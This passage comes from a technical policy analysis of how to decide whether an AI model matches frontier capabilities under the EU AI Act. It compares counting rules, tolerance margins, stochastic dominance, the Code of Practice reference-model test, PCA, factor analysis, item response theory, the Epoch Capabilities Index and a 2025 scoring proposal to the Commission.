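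Double counting is a problem here too. If five of six benchmarks test coding, a candidate can meet a five-of-six rule without any skill in the subject that the sixth one tests. A regulator could group the benchmarks by subject and count the subjects in which the candidate matches the frontier, but it would then need a rule for combining the scores within each group.

### Noise and tolerance margins

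Suppose the candidate is truly equal to the reference on every benchmark, and the measured scores differ only by independent random noise. Ignoring exact ties, the candidate has a 50% chance of matching on each benchmark. With 4 benchmarks, its chance of matching on all of them is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Its chance of matching on at least 2 is 11/16, or 68.75%, and its chance of matching on at least 1 is 15/16, or 93.75%. With 12 benchmarks, its chance of matching on all of them is 1 in 4,096, or about 0.02%.

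The reference model itself would be no more likely to match its own recorded scores if someone retested it on fresh questions. To have a 50% chance of matching on all 12 benchmarks, a candidate would need to be truly better on each by about 1.6 standard errors of the difference (the typical size of the noise in the gap between two scores). That is about 5 points for two models that score around 70% on separate samples of 400 questions.

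Requiring a match on the same share of benchmarks does not keep the difficulty the same either. An equal candidate has a 31.25% chance of matching on at least 3 of 4 benchmarks, but a 7.3% chance of matching on at least 9 of 12. Noise that affects all benchmarks together, such as a developer's skill in prompting its own model, would bring these figures closer to 50%.

With a tolerance margin, a benchmark counts as matched if the candidate scores no more than a fixed amount below the reference. The next table gives the chance that a truly equal candidate passes, assuming normally distributed noise. The margin is in standard errors of the difference, and one standard error is about 3.2 points in the example with 400 questions.

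| Required matches | No margin | One standard error | Two standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4 of 4 | 6.25% | 50% | 91% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 68.75% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| At least 1 of 4 | 93.75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| All 12 of 12 | 0.02% | 13% | 76% |

A margin also lets weaker models pass more often. With four benchmarks and a margin of two standard errors, a candidate that is truly one standard error worse on every benchmark still matches on all of them half the time. If matching on any one benchmark is enough, the same candidate passes without a margin half the time with 4 benchmarks and 87% of the time with 12. A margin therefore makes most sense with a strict count, where noise would otherwise exclude nearly every equally capable model.

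Testing laboratories face a similar problem when certifying that a product meets a specification. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, defines a decision rule as an agreed process that explains how to use the measured value and what role measurement uncertainty plays. For benchmark scores, allowing models to score somewhat below the reference model mistakenly includes more of them in the class, while requiring them to beat it by a clear distance mistakenly excludes more.

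Matching within a margin is also not transitive. With a margin of 3 points, a model scoring 74 matches one scoring 77, which matches one scoring 80, but the first does not match the third. If every model that matched became a reference for the next, the score required for parity could fall gradually without anyone deciding to lower it.

### A counting rule from poverty measurement

Economists who measure poverty have worked out counting rules in more detail. A person can have enough income but no clean water or schooling. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) proposes a "dual cutoff" method for deciding whether such a person is poor. Each dimension, such as income or schooling, has its own cutoff, *z*ⱼ, and a person whose level is below it is deprived in that dimension. A person is poor if the number of dimensions in which they are deprived, *c*, is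 at least a second cutoff, *k*.

The existing "union" method counts a person as poor if they are deprived in at least one dimension, while the "intersection" method requires deprivation in every dimension. Alkire and Foster object that with many dimensions the union method will often classify most of the population as poor, while the intersection method misses people who are deprived in many dimensions but not all, such as someone who lacks everything except good health. Earlier studies had used cutoffs between these extremes. For example, *Poor Britain*, a 1985 book by Mack and Lansley, counted people as poor if they had at least 3 of 26 deprivations.

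Applied to AI models, the method counts shortfalls from the frontier. Under the union method, one shortfall is enough to put a model below the frontier, so a candidate must match on every benchmark. The objection to the union method therefore also applies to this "all" rule. With many benchmarks, the rule puts nearly every model below the frontier, including some that few people would place there.

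Alkire and Foster apply a cut-off to each dimension before they add anything up. If they instead combined all achievements into one measure of well-being and applied a single cut-off to that, a very high income could make up for a lack of schooling. Under their method, further gains in a dimension where a person already has enough never change that person's status. The method also works with data that only have an order, such as a five-step health rating, because rescaling a dimension and its cut-off together leaves the count unchanged. So it makes no difference whether benchmark scores are in percentages or log-odds. But someone has to justify the cut-offs *z*ⱼ, and under the AI Act they would have to rise with the frontier.

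The method also allows unequal weights, which can mislead as much as the weights in an average. *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* shows that different weights and cut-offs can identify the same people as poor, and that a dimension's weight does not reliably reflect its importance. Suppose coding has a weight of 0.5, science 0.3 and long documents 0.2, and a candidate needs matches worth at least 0.6. It passes if it matches on coding and at least one of the others, and fails otherwise. Science and long documents are therefore interchangeable, despite their different weights. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with a cut-off of 0.65 produce the same verdicts. The paper recommends describing such a rule by its "minimum deprivation bundles", the smallest combinations of deprivations that make a person poor. A regulator could likewise publish the smallest sets of benchmarks that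 are enough for parity, which would be easier to debate than a list of weights.

### Dominance with statistical tests

Pareto dominance does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores, and counting rules mostly don't either. Jansen, Nalenz and Schollmeyer proposed a way to use the size of the gaps without choosing weights in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022). They compare classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on many data sets and by several measures of quality. For some measures, such as accuracy, the size of a difference is meaningful, while others may only have an order, such as slow, medium and fast.

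One classifier dominates another in this sense if its expected value is at least as high under every allowed scoring function. An allowed function never gives a better result a lower value, and it reflects the size of differences where size is meaningful. This extends checking every set of weights to a much wider family of rules.

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four data sets. One classifier has accuracies of 0.75, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96, and another has 0.99, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75, so neither beats the other on every data set. When each classifier's results are sorted from best to worst, only the top accuracies differ, at 0.96 for the first classifier and 0.99 for the second, and the training speeds correspond too. The second classifier therefore dominates the first if the data sets are equally likely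 draws from one population.

The set of classifiers that no other strictly dominates in this sense is never larger than the ordinary undominated set and can be much smaller. Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and prediction time on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. All seven were undominated in the ordinary sense, but only three were undominated under the new definition.

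Those three describe only the sample, so Jansen and colleagues added a statistical test of whether a classifier belongs to the undominated set in the wider population. The test starts by assuming that it does not, compares it with each rival, and rejects the assumption only if it can rule out dominance by every rival. They tested a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, against six rivals. With a 5% limit on the overall risk of error, the test ruled out dominance by four of them. That result would have held even if 7 of the 80 data sets had come from some arbitrary other source.

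*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to compare human writing with five ways of generating text from a language model. It combined an automatic quality score with human ratings, and found the human text still competitive. This might be useful to a regulator whose evidence included expert ratings.

The method is less suitable for deciding frontier parity because it treats data sets as interchangeable, which is reasonable for 80 similar sorting tasks but not when one benchmark measures coding and another biology. It also tests whether rivals dominate the candidate, and ruling that out does not show that the candidate matches any of them. With too little data, the candidate stays outside the leading group by default. The AI Act has the opposite default above 10^25 operations, where the provider has to rebut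 the presumption.

### Benchmark-by-benchmark comparison in the EU Code of Practice

EU guidance already contains a comparison in which a better result on one measure cannot offset a worse result on another, though it serves a different purpose. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider compares a model already in the systemic-risk class with a "safe reference model". The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three models from one family together (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) and shows that Opus is safe.

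Appendix 2.2 of the chapter sets three conditions, which apply to each systemic risk separately:

- The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise than with the reference model.
- The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference's. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art and cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.
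- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Under the second condition, a lower score on one benchmark cannot make up for a higher score on another. However, the provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must also build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and gaps in its information. The allowance for minor increases makes the condition easier to meet, while the safety margin makes it harder. The Code doesn't specify the size of either, or a minimum number of benchmarks. Each extra benchmark makes the condition harder to meet, so a provider has some reason to call few of them relevant.

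The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment and had a report submitted to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Requiring a full assessment probably limits drift through chains of near matches, unless an assessment with exempted parts also counts as full.

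A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. If the reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

The Code's rule works in the opposite direction from a test of frontier parity. A provider gets lighter treatment by showing that, on every benchmark, the new model is no more capable than the old one, so a single clearly higher score can be enough to lose it. If a parity test required a match on every benchmark, a single low score would keep a model out of the class. Copying the Code's "all" into a parity test would therefore turn a cautious rule into a lenient one. An equally cautious test would find parity if the candidate clearly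 exceeds the reference on any benchmark, which is close to a counting rule with *k* = 1.

Another exemption in the same chapter gives no rule for comparing scores. Commitment 6, on protecting models from theft, does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. If "inferior" means scoring lower on every benchmark, few models will qualify once the list of benchmarks is long. If it means having a lower average score, a model can be exempt even when it is well ahead of the best downloadable model in hacking or biology.

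## Estimating one underlying ability from many benchmarks

Latent-ability methods use benchmark scores to estimate an underlying ability that nobody can observe directly, much as psychologists estimate intelligence from answers on a test. Averages and counting rules work directly on the scores, without estimating an underlying ability.

Like averages, these methods are suitable if "capabilities" is read as a general level. They also have two advantages for the regulator: it doesn't have to choose the weights, because they are estimated from the data, and some of the methods can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Both advantages depend on there being a single ability to estimate, or something close to it.

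### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes four steps:

1. Standardise the scores on each benchmark, so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Find the weights, with squares that sum to 1, that give the weighted sum of scores the largest possible variance across models. This sum is the first principal component.
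4. Repeat for a second component that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The total variance of *n* standardised benchmarks is *n*, so the share captured by the first component is its variance, known as its eigenvalue, divided by *n*.

Suppose a regulator has two coding tests and one biology test. The coding tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with the biology test. The first principal component then gives each coding test a weight of 0.63 and the biology test a weight of 0.46. Its eigenvalue is 2.09, so it captures 70% of the variance. If every pair of tests had the same positive correlation, the weights would be equal and the component would rank models exactly as the mean standardised score does.

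PCA only summarises the table of scores. Calling the first component "capability" is an interpretation, and the component also includes skills that only one test measures, as well as noise. Standard PCA needs a complete table, so the analyst has to fill in missing scores or drop the models that lack them.

Using components as capability scores for language models goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to resources such as training compute. Researchers usually find one by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive, but Ruan and colleagues used the benchmark results of existing models instead. They found that a few components explained much of the variation in scores. Within some model families, the component scores rose by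 a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, which is one reason the AI Act's compute threshold is only a proxy.

The scoring method proposed to the European Commission in 2025 uses PCA to classify models, whereas Ruan and colleagues used it to predict performance, including on tasks where a model acts as an agent.

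### Factor analysis

Factor analysis separates what a benchmark shares with the others from what is specific to it. With a single factor, the model is

*z*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is a model's standardised score on benchmark *i* and *f* is its ability. The loading *λ*ᵢ is the strength of the link between the two, and *e*ᵢ covers everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. The method assumes that these specific parts are unrelated to ability and to each other, so the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings.

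In the example, the loadings are 0.89 for each coding test and 0.45 for biology. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives their correlation, which is 0.8 between coding tests and 0.4 between a coding test and biology. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 80% for each coding test and 20% for biology.

The final step is to estimate each model's ability from its scores. The best linear estimate weights each test in proportion to *λ*ᵢ / (1 − *λ*ᵢ²), so each coding test counts eight times as much as biology, compared with only 1.4 times under PCA. Factor analysis treats whatever the two coding tests have in common as the ability, and most of the variation in biology as irrelevant to it. With two biology tests and one coding test, biology would dominate instead. Taking the weights from the data therefore doesn't solve double counting,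 and in this case makes it worse.

### Item response theory

IRT comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It models the chance that a test-taker answers a particular question correctly. In the one-parameter version,

success probability = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if two units above, and 27% if one unit below. The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, so the gap in log-odds between two models is the same on every question.

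The two-parameter version adds a slope for how sharply a question or test separates models:

success probability = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares two benchmarks in its *Methodology*. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. So when a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

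If two models answer the same questions, the one-parameter version gives the higher ability to the one with more right answers. The two-parameter version ranks them by the sum of the slopes of the questions each got right, so a right answer to a steeper question counts for more. Among questions with the same slope, those near a model's own level give the most information about its ability. A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about 13 times as much information as one with a 98% chance.

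| Method | What it models | How scores relate to ability | Missing scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | All variance in the scores | The component is a weighted sum of scores, with no separate term for error | Standard version needs a complete table |
| Factor analysis | Variance that benchmarks share | A straight line, plus a part specific to each benchmark | Standard version needs a complete table |
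| IRT | The chance of a right answer | An S-shaped curve | Uses whatever results exist |

### Comparing models that took different tests

IRT can use an incomplete table of scores because a test's difficulty is the same for every model. Suppose model L scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. The one-parameter formula puts its ability two units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test is two units harder. Model M took only the easy test and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that test. Model N took only the hard test and scored 27%, which puts it one unit below that test and therefore one unit above the easy one. M and N have the same estimated ability, although they have no test in common.

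This comparison relies entirely on L. If L's developer had given it better tools for the hard test and it had scored 60%, the hard test would appear only 1.6 units harder. N's estimated ability would fall from 1 to 0.6, below M's, even though N's score had not changed. One odd result matters less when many models have taken both tests. If no model has taken tests from both of two groups, the scores alone cannot show how models tested on one group compare with models tested on the other.

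Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, enough to fill about a fifth of the table. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models are among those compared, funded the work and employs two of the five researchers. Because results on individual questions are often unavailable, they fitted the two-parameter curve to each benchmark's overall score:

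score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))

Here *C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, and *D*ᵦ and *α*ᵦ are the difficulty and slope of benchmark *b*. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from their own organisation, which tests models consistently, and others came from outside sources with varying test conditions.

To fit the curves, a program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. Without that penalty, many sets of values would fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every slope and halve every capability and difficulty. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense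 reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at that rate, so a cut-off among them would separate models with very similar scores.

The formula predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. The rate of progress is also fairly stable. It was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 100 repeats that each left out some benchmarks at random. This supports using the scale to study trends, but it doesn't show whether a particular model near a cut-off would stay on the same side.

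The error bars on these estimates are of little use for a legal finding. They show how far a value can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse, and the 5% threshold is arbitrary. They do not give the probability that one model is more capable than another.

The units also depend on the shape of the curve used to relate ability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the S-shaped curve explained 86.4%. But the two shapes imply different distances between models. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 90% to 98% on one benchmark takes about five times as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 58%. On the straight line, both rises take the same amount. A cut-off set a fixed distance below the reference could therefore include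 different models depending on the shape.

Double counting is also a problem here. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. The index combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*.

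A Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It then gives more probability to the combinations that make the observed scores more likely. The result is a probability distribution for each AI model's capability. Epoch AI publishes the mean, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold. The method allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and assumes less noise when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

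The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so their scores have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. If GPT-5 were the reference model, the uncertainty about its ability would appear in the candidate's interval instead. As with vote-based ratings, a cut-off set as a percentage of the reference's score would be arbitrary.

Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether one model matches another. In Epoch AI's figures for the frontier trend, which use an earlier version of the index, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, but if the errors were independent and normally distributed, the probability that Gemini was at least as capable as o3 would be only about 8%.

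The Bayesian version can calculate such probabilities directly, by simulating many plausible sets of values and counting how often the candidate matches or beats the reference. A regulator would still have to decide what probability is enough. Requiring 50% would follow the best estimate, while 95% would exclude most models that are truly equal to the reference. With few tests, many comparisons would be inconclusive. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the ECI method to 12 AI agents on 48 computer-science tasks, and the intervals separated only agents that were far apart.

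A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the ECI, because scores outside that range carry little information. A new model that scored above 90% on nearly every available benchmark would receive no ECI value, even if it were plainly ahead of all others. A legal test based on the same method would need a separate rule for this case, or harder benchmarks.

### How many abilities there are

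Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks. A single underlying ability could explain this, but the same pattern would appear if coding, science and long-document skills were separate and companies improved all of them with each new generation of models.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested these explanations on results that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The company runs every model under the same conditions. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main analysis used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks in which a model uses tools. The others cover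 academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

The first principal component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of 12, so it explained 79.4% of the variance. Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, comparing each eigenvalue with a limit from random data of the same size. The first eigenvalue was far above its limit of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its limit of 1.57. By this rule, the table supports one factor, and the economic benchmarks do not form a separate one.

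In Zhu's three-factor model, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variance that benchmarks share. A single factor would account for all of it by definition, so Zhu used three, although none of the rules for choosing the number of factors favoured three. The first factor's share rises to 90.2% with only one configuration per model, and to 94.5% with rank correlations. The evidence for a dominant factor is therefore stronger than for any particular percentage.

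Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the factor's share of the variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance for a large date effect. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

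Removing the trend also removes real progress, because newer models are usually better. Still, the result matters for the AI Act, which compares a candidate with the most advanced models of its time. A table of scores that covers several years can look one-dimensional largely because it mixes old and new models. Among models released in the same few months, specialisation may explain more of the differences in scores.

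*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar pattern with model size. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, one factor explained 72% of common variance and correlated with the number of parameters. After Kearns removed the effect of size predicted by a scaling law, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but the tests remain clearly related without it.

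Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than a single index does. Each test predicted one benchmark's scores from the other 11, for AI models not used to fit the prediction. With ridge regression, a linear method that limits large coefficients, the plain mean of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the squared error on standardised scores by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. On the eight other benchmarks, the average reduction was 0.048.

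So the scores contain some information that a single index misses, and that information isn't specific to economic tasks. But the factors' advantage is small and depends on the prediction method. With random forests and gradient boosting, two methods based on decision trees, the factors did worse than the mean, by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. These methods predicted economic scores less accurately overall, and 96 configurations is a small sample for them, so the linear result deserves more weight. The linear result also held when Zhu used two, four or five factors instead of three.

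The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, while the plain mean explained 77%. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine the first factor's direction in this calculation. A regulator who replaced the plain mean with the first factor could get a worse measure of general capability.

Other studies find more dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2026) found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. More varied tests can reveal more skills, but the number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, together with a threshold for the total variance explained.

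Kaiser's rule gets easier to pass as benchmarks are added. A factor must explain just over 8.3% of the total variance with 12 benchmarks, but only 2.3% with 44. Random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks would typically produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3, so some of the eight factors could be due to chance. The eight factors may also be correlated with each other, so they don't rule out one strong general factor. In Zhu's three-factor model after the date adjustment, two of the three correlations between factors were 0.67 and 0.72.

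### Using an ability score in a legal finding

A single number is probably good enough to separate models that are far apart in ability, whichever method produces it. Models with uneven skills that fall near the cut-off are harder to classify. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular fields. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but 155 in general. If the reference model scored 158 on both, this model would exceed it in mathematics but fall short overall. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics benchmarks, than their general scores predict. In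 mathematics, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more for risk. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. A model could therefore match the leaders at breaking into computer networks even if its general score doesn't reflect this. The general score might meet only part of the standard in Recital 111. A regulator could add a separate score for each dangerous skill, but would then need a rule for combining the results.

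Missing scores are another problem, because the standard IRT calculation assumes that whether a score is missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. Developers who want to impress customers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting independent ones. Under the AI Act, a provider near the cut-off could have the opposite incentive and publish results only on benchmarks where its model is relatively weak. A fixed list of required tests would limit this.

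The estimates can also change after a verdict. Epoch AI notes that, because the ECI calculates all its values together, a model's value may shift slightly even if its data have not changed, as N's did in the earlier example. Near a cut-off, this could reverse the verdict, as adding new models can under mean rank or min-max scaling.

A regulator could prevent this by freezing each benchmark's difficulty and slope on a set date and estimating only the candidate's ability. Epoch AI does something similar for its mathematics and software indices, which take their difficulty and slope values from its general index. Anyone with the candidate's scores could then repeat the calculation. When the regulator had to replace the frozen benchmarks with harder ones, it could put the new ones on the same scale by running enough models, ideally including the reference model, on both sets.

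## The method proposed to the European Commission in 2025

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a complete scoring rule for the comparison in Article 3(64). The rule uses principal component analysis (PCA) to combine a model's benchmark scores into one number, then compares that number with a reference model's.

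The three wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025. It is one of six studies by a pool of 15 experts who worked with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. None of the six represents the Commission's position, and the editors ask readers to treat them as their authors' opinions. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider it outside the study's scope to decide whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

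### From benchmark scores to one number

The regulator starts by choosing benchmarks, ideally with help from an expert group. Each benchmark should be widely accepted (more than 100 citations is one suggested sign) and publicly available. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the other benchmarks don't cover. It should also be affordable, meaning roughly $1,000 in computing costs and three days of one skilled person's time.

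The proposal lists six benchmarks. Two of these test models as agents that use tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified asks the model to fix real bugs in software projects, and MLE-bench gives it machine-learning engineering tasks. The proposal calls for at least one agent benchmark in the set, but its worked example uses only the other four, so the published formula does not measure these skills.

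| Benchmark | What it tests | Normalised weight | Standard deviation in the example, in points | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects, with ten answer options | 0.264 | 20 | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 0.251 | 15 | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of competition mathematics | 0.251 | 22 | 2.30 |
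| HumanEval | Short programming tasks, checked by running the code | 0.233 | 23 | 1.98 |

The authors ran these four on 33 models, standardised the scores on each benchmark and took the first principal component. Let *p*, *g*, *m* and *h* be a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions. The formula is then:

overall score = 2.60*p* + 3.27*g* + 2.30*m* + 1.98*h* − 5.25

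Subtracting 5.25 gives a model with average scores a result of about zero. GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%. Its result is 0.99, which becomes the cut-off. (Anyone who repeats the sum with the rounded coefficients will get 0.98.)

The normalised weights are nearly equal because the first component draws on all four benchmarks to a similar degree. These weights apply to standardised scores, but the formula uses raw scores, so each coefficient is the benchmark's weight in the component divided by the standard deviation of its scores. (The weights in the component are about twice the normalised ones because their squares must sum to 1.) The coefficient is about 0.50 / 0.153 = 3.27 for GPQA-diamond and 0.466 / 0.235 = 1.98 for HumanEval. One point on GPQA-diamond therefore counts as much as 1.65 points on HumanEval, mainly because the 33 models'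 scores are closer together on GPQA-diamond.

### Choosing the reference model

The formula ranks models but doesn't determine where the frontier begins. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that decision to the enforcement authority, which they say should weigh "legal, policy and risk considerations". They used GPT-4o as the threshold, but call that choice arbitrary and say OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

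The number of models that pass depends heavily on the reference model. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models pass, from five companies, while with o1-preview only two pass, both from OpenAI. The 33 models don't cover the whole market, so neither count is a forecast, but a single provider is hard to reconcile with the 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters had in mind.

PCA can't help with this choice. The proposal suggests choosing a reference that the regulator would consider to be on the border of inclusion, and setting the cut-off between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable model outside that group. Both suggestions assume that the regulator already has a view about which models are in the group. The method adds consistency by applying the same test to every later candidate.

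### The simpler version, the screen and the updates

For a wider audience, Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1. The weights can come from the first component, which makes each almost exactly 0.25, or the regulator can set them, perhaps after consulting experts. With equal weights, GPT-4o gets 0.64. The authors think this version probably loses very little and would recommend it to a regulator who wants the simplest reasonable approach.

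It is a different rule, though, because a point on GPQA-diamond now counts the same as a point on HumanEval. It also makes disagreements about weights more visible. If experts doubled the weight of coding, that would be an open value judgement, which a provider could contest more easily than a coefficient that depends on how widely the scores of 33 models varied.

A tiered screen spares weaker models the full set of tests. The percentages are only illustrative:

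1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not frontier, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The limits here are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the overall score.

In the study's table, step 1 would remove 19 of the 33 models. Step 2 is ambiguous, since it could exclude models that miss either limit or only those that miss both. Llama 3.1 405B misses only the science limit and Claude 3 Opus misses only the mathematics limit, so whether step 2 excludes them depends on the reading, though neither would reach the GPT-4o cut-off anyway.

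The screen is stricter than the formula in one respect, because a high score on one benchmark cannot make up for a low score on another. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 90% on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 95% on HumanEval would get 3.31 from the formula, higher than any model in the table, but its MMLU-Pro score would exclude it at step 1. This combination of scores is unlikely to arise naturally, but a provider might aim for it.

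Every six months, the regulator would review the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions. A benchmark counts as saturated, and must be removed, once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling. The regulator may set a lower ceiling if the answer key is wrong for some questions. It would probably need that discretion. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025, but the top three models in their table scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so it would not count as saturated under the rule as written. A perfect score on all four benchmarks gives a combined score of 4.90, and o3-mini already had 3.11, which leaves limited room for differences between later models' scores.

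Six months is also a tight schedule for EU lawmaking. If the benchmarks had to be in a delegated act, the period for Parliament or the Council to object could take the full six months. Non-binding guidelines would be quicker to change.

### Failed runs in the example data

DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, ranks 31st of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, ranks fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens (the units of text that a model produces) before it could submit an answer. It scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

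The paper reports this failure and describes the example as a proof of concept with "many known failures". Other rows also look wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview. Llama 2 13B has 0% on three benchmarks and 39.3% on GPQA-diamond. The same 39.3% appears in the row for Llama 2 7B, and it equals the average of the other 31 models' scores. Both figures are probably fill-ins for missing results, since the paper says that a small number of entries were estimated.

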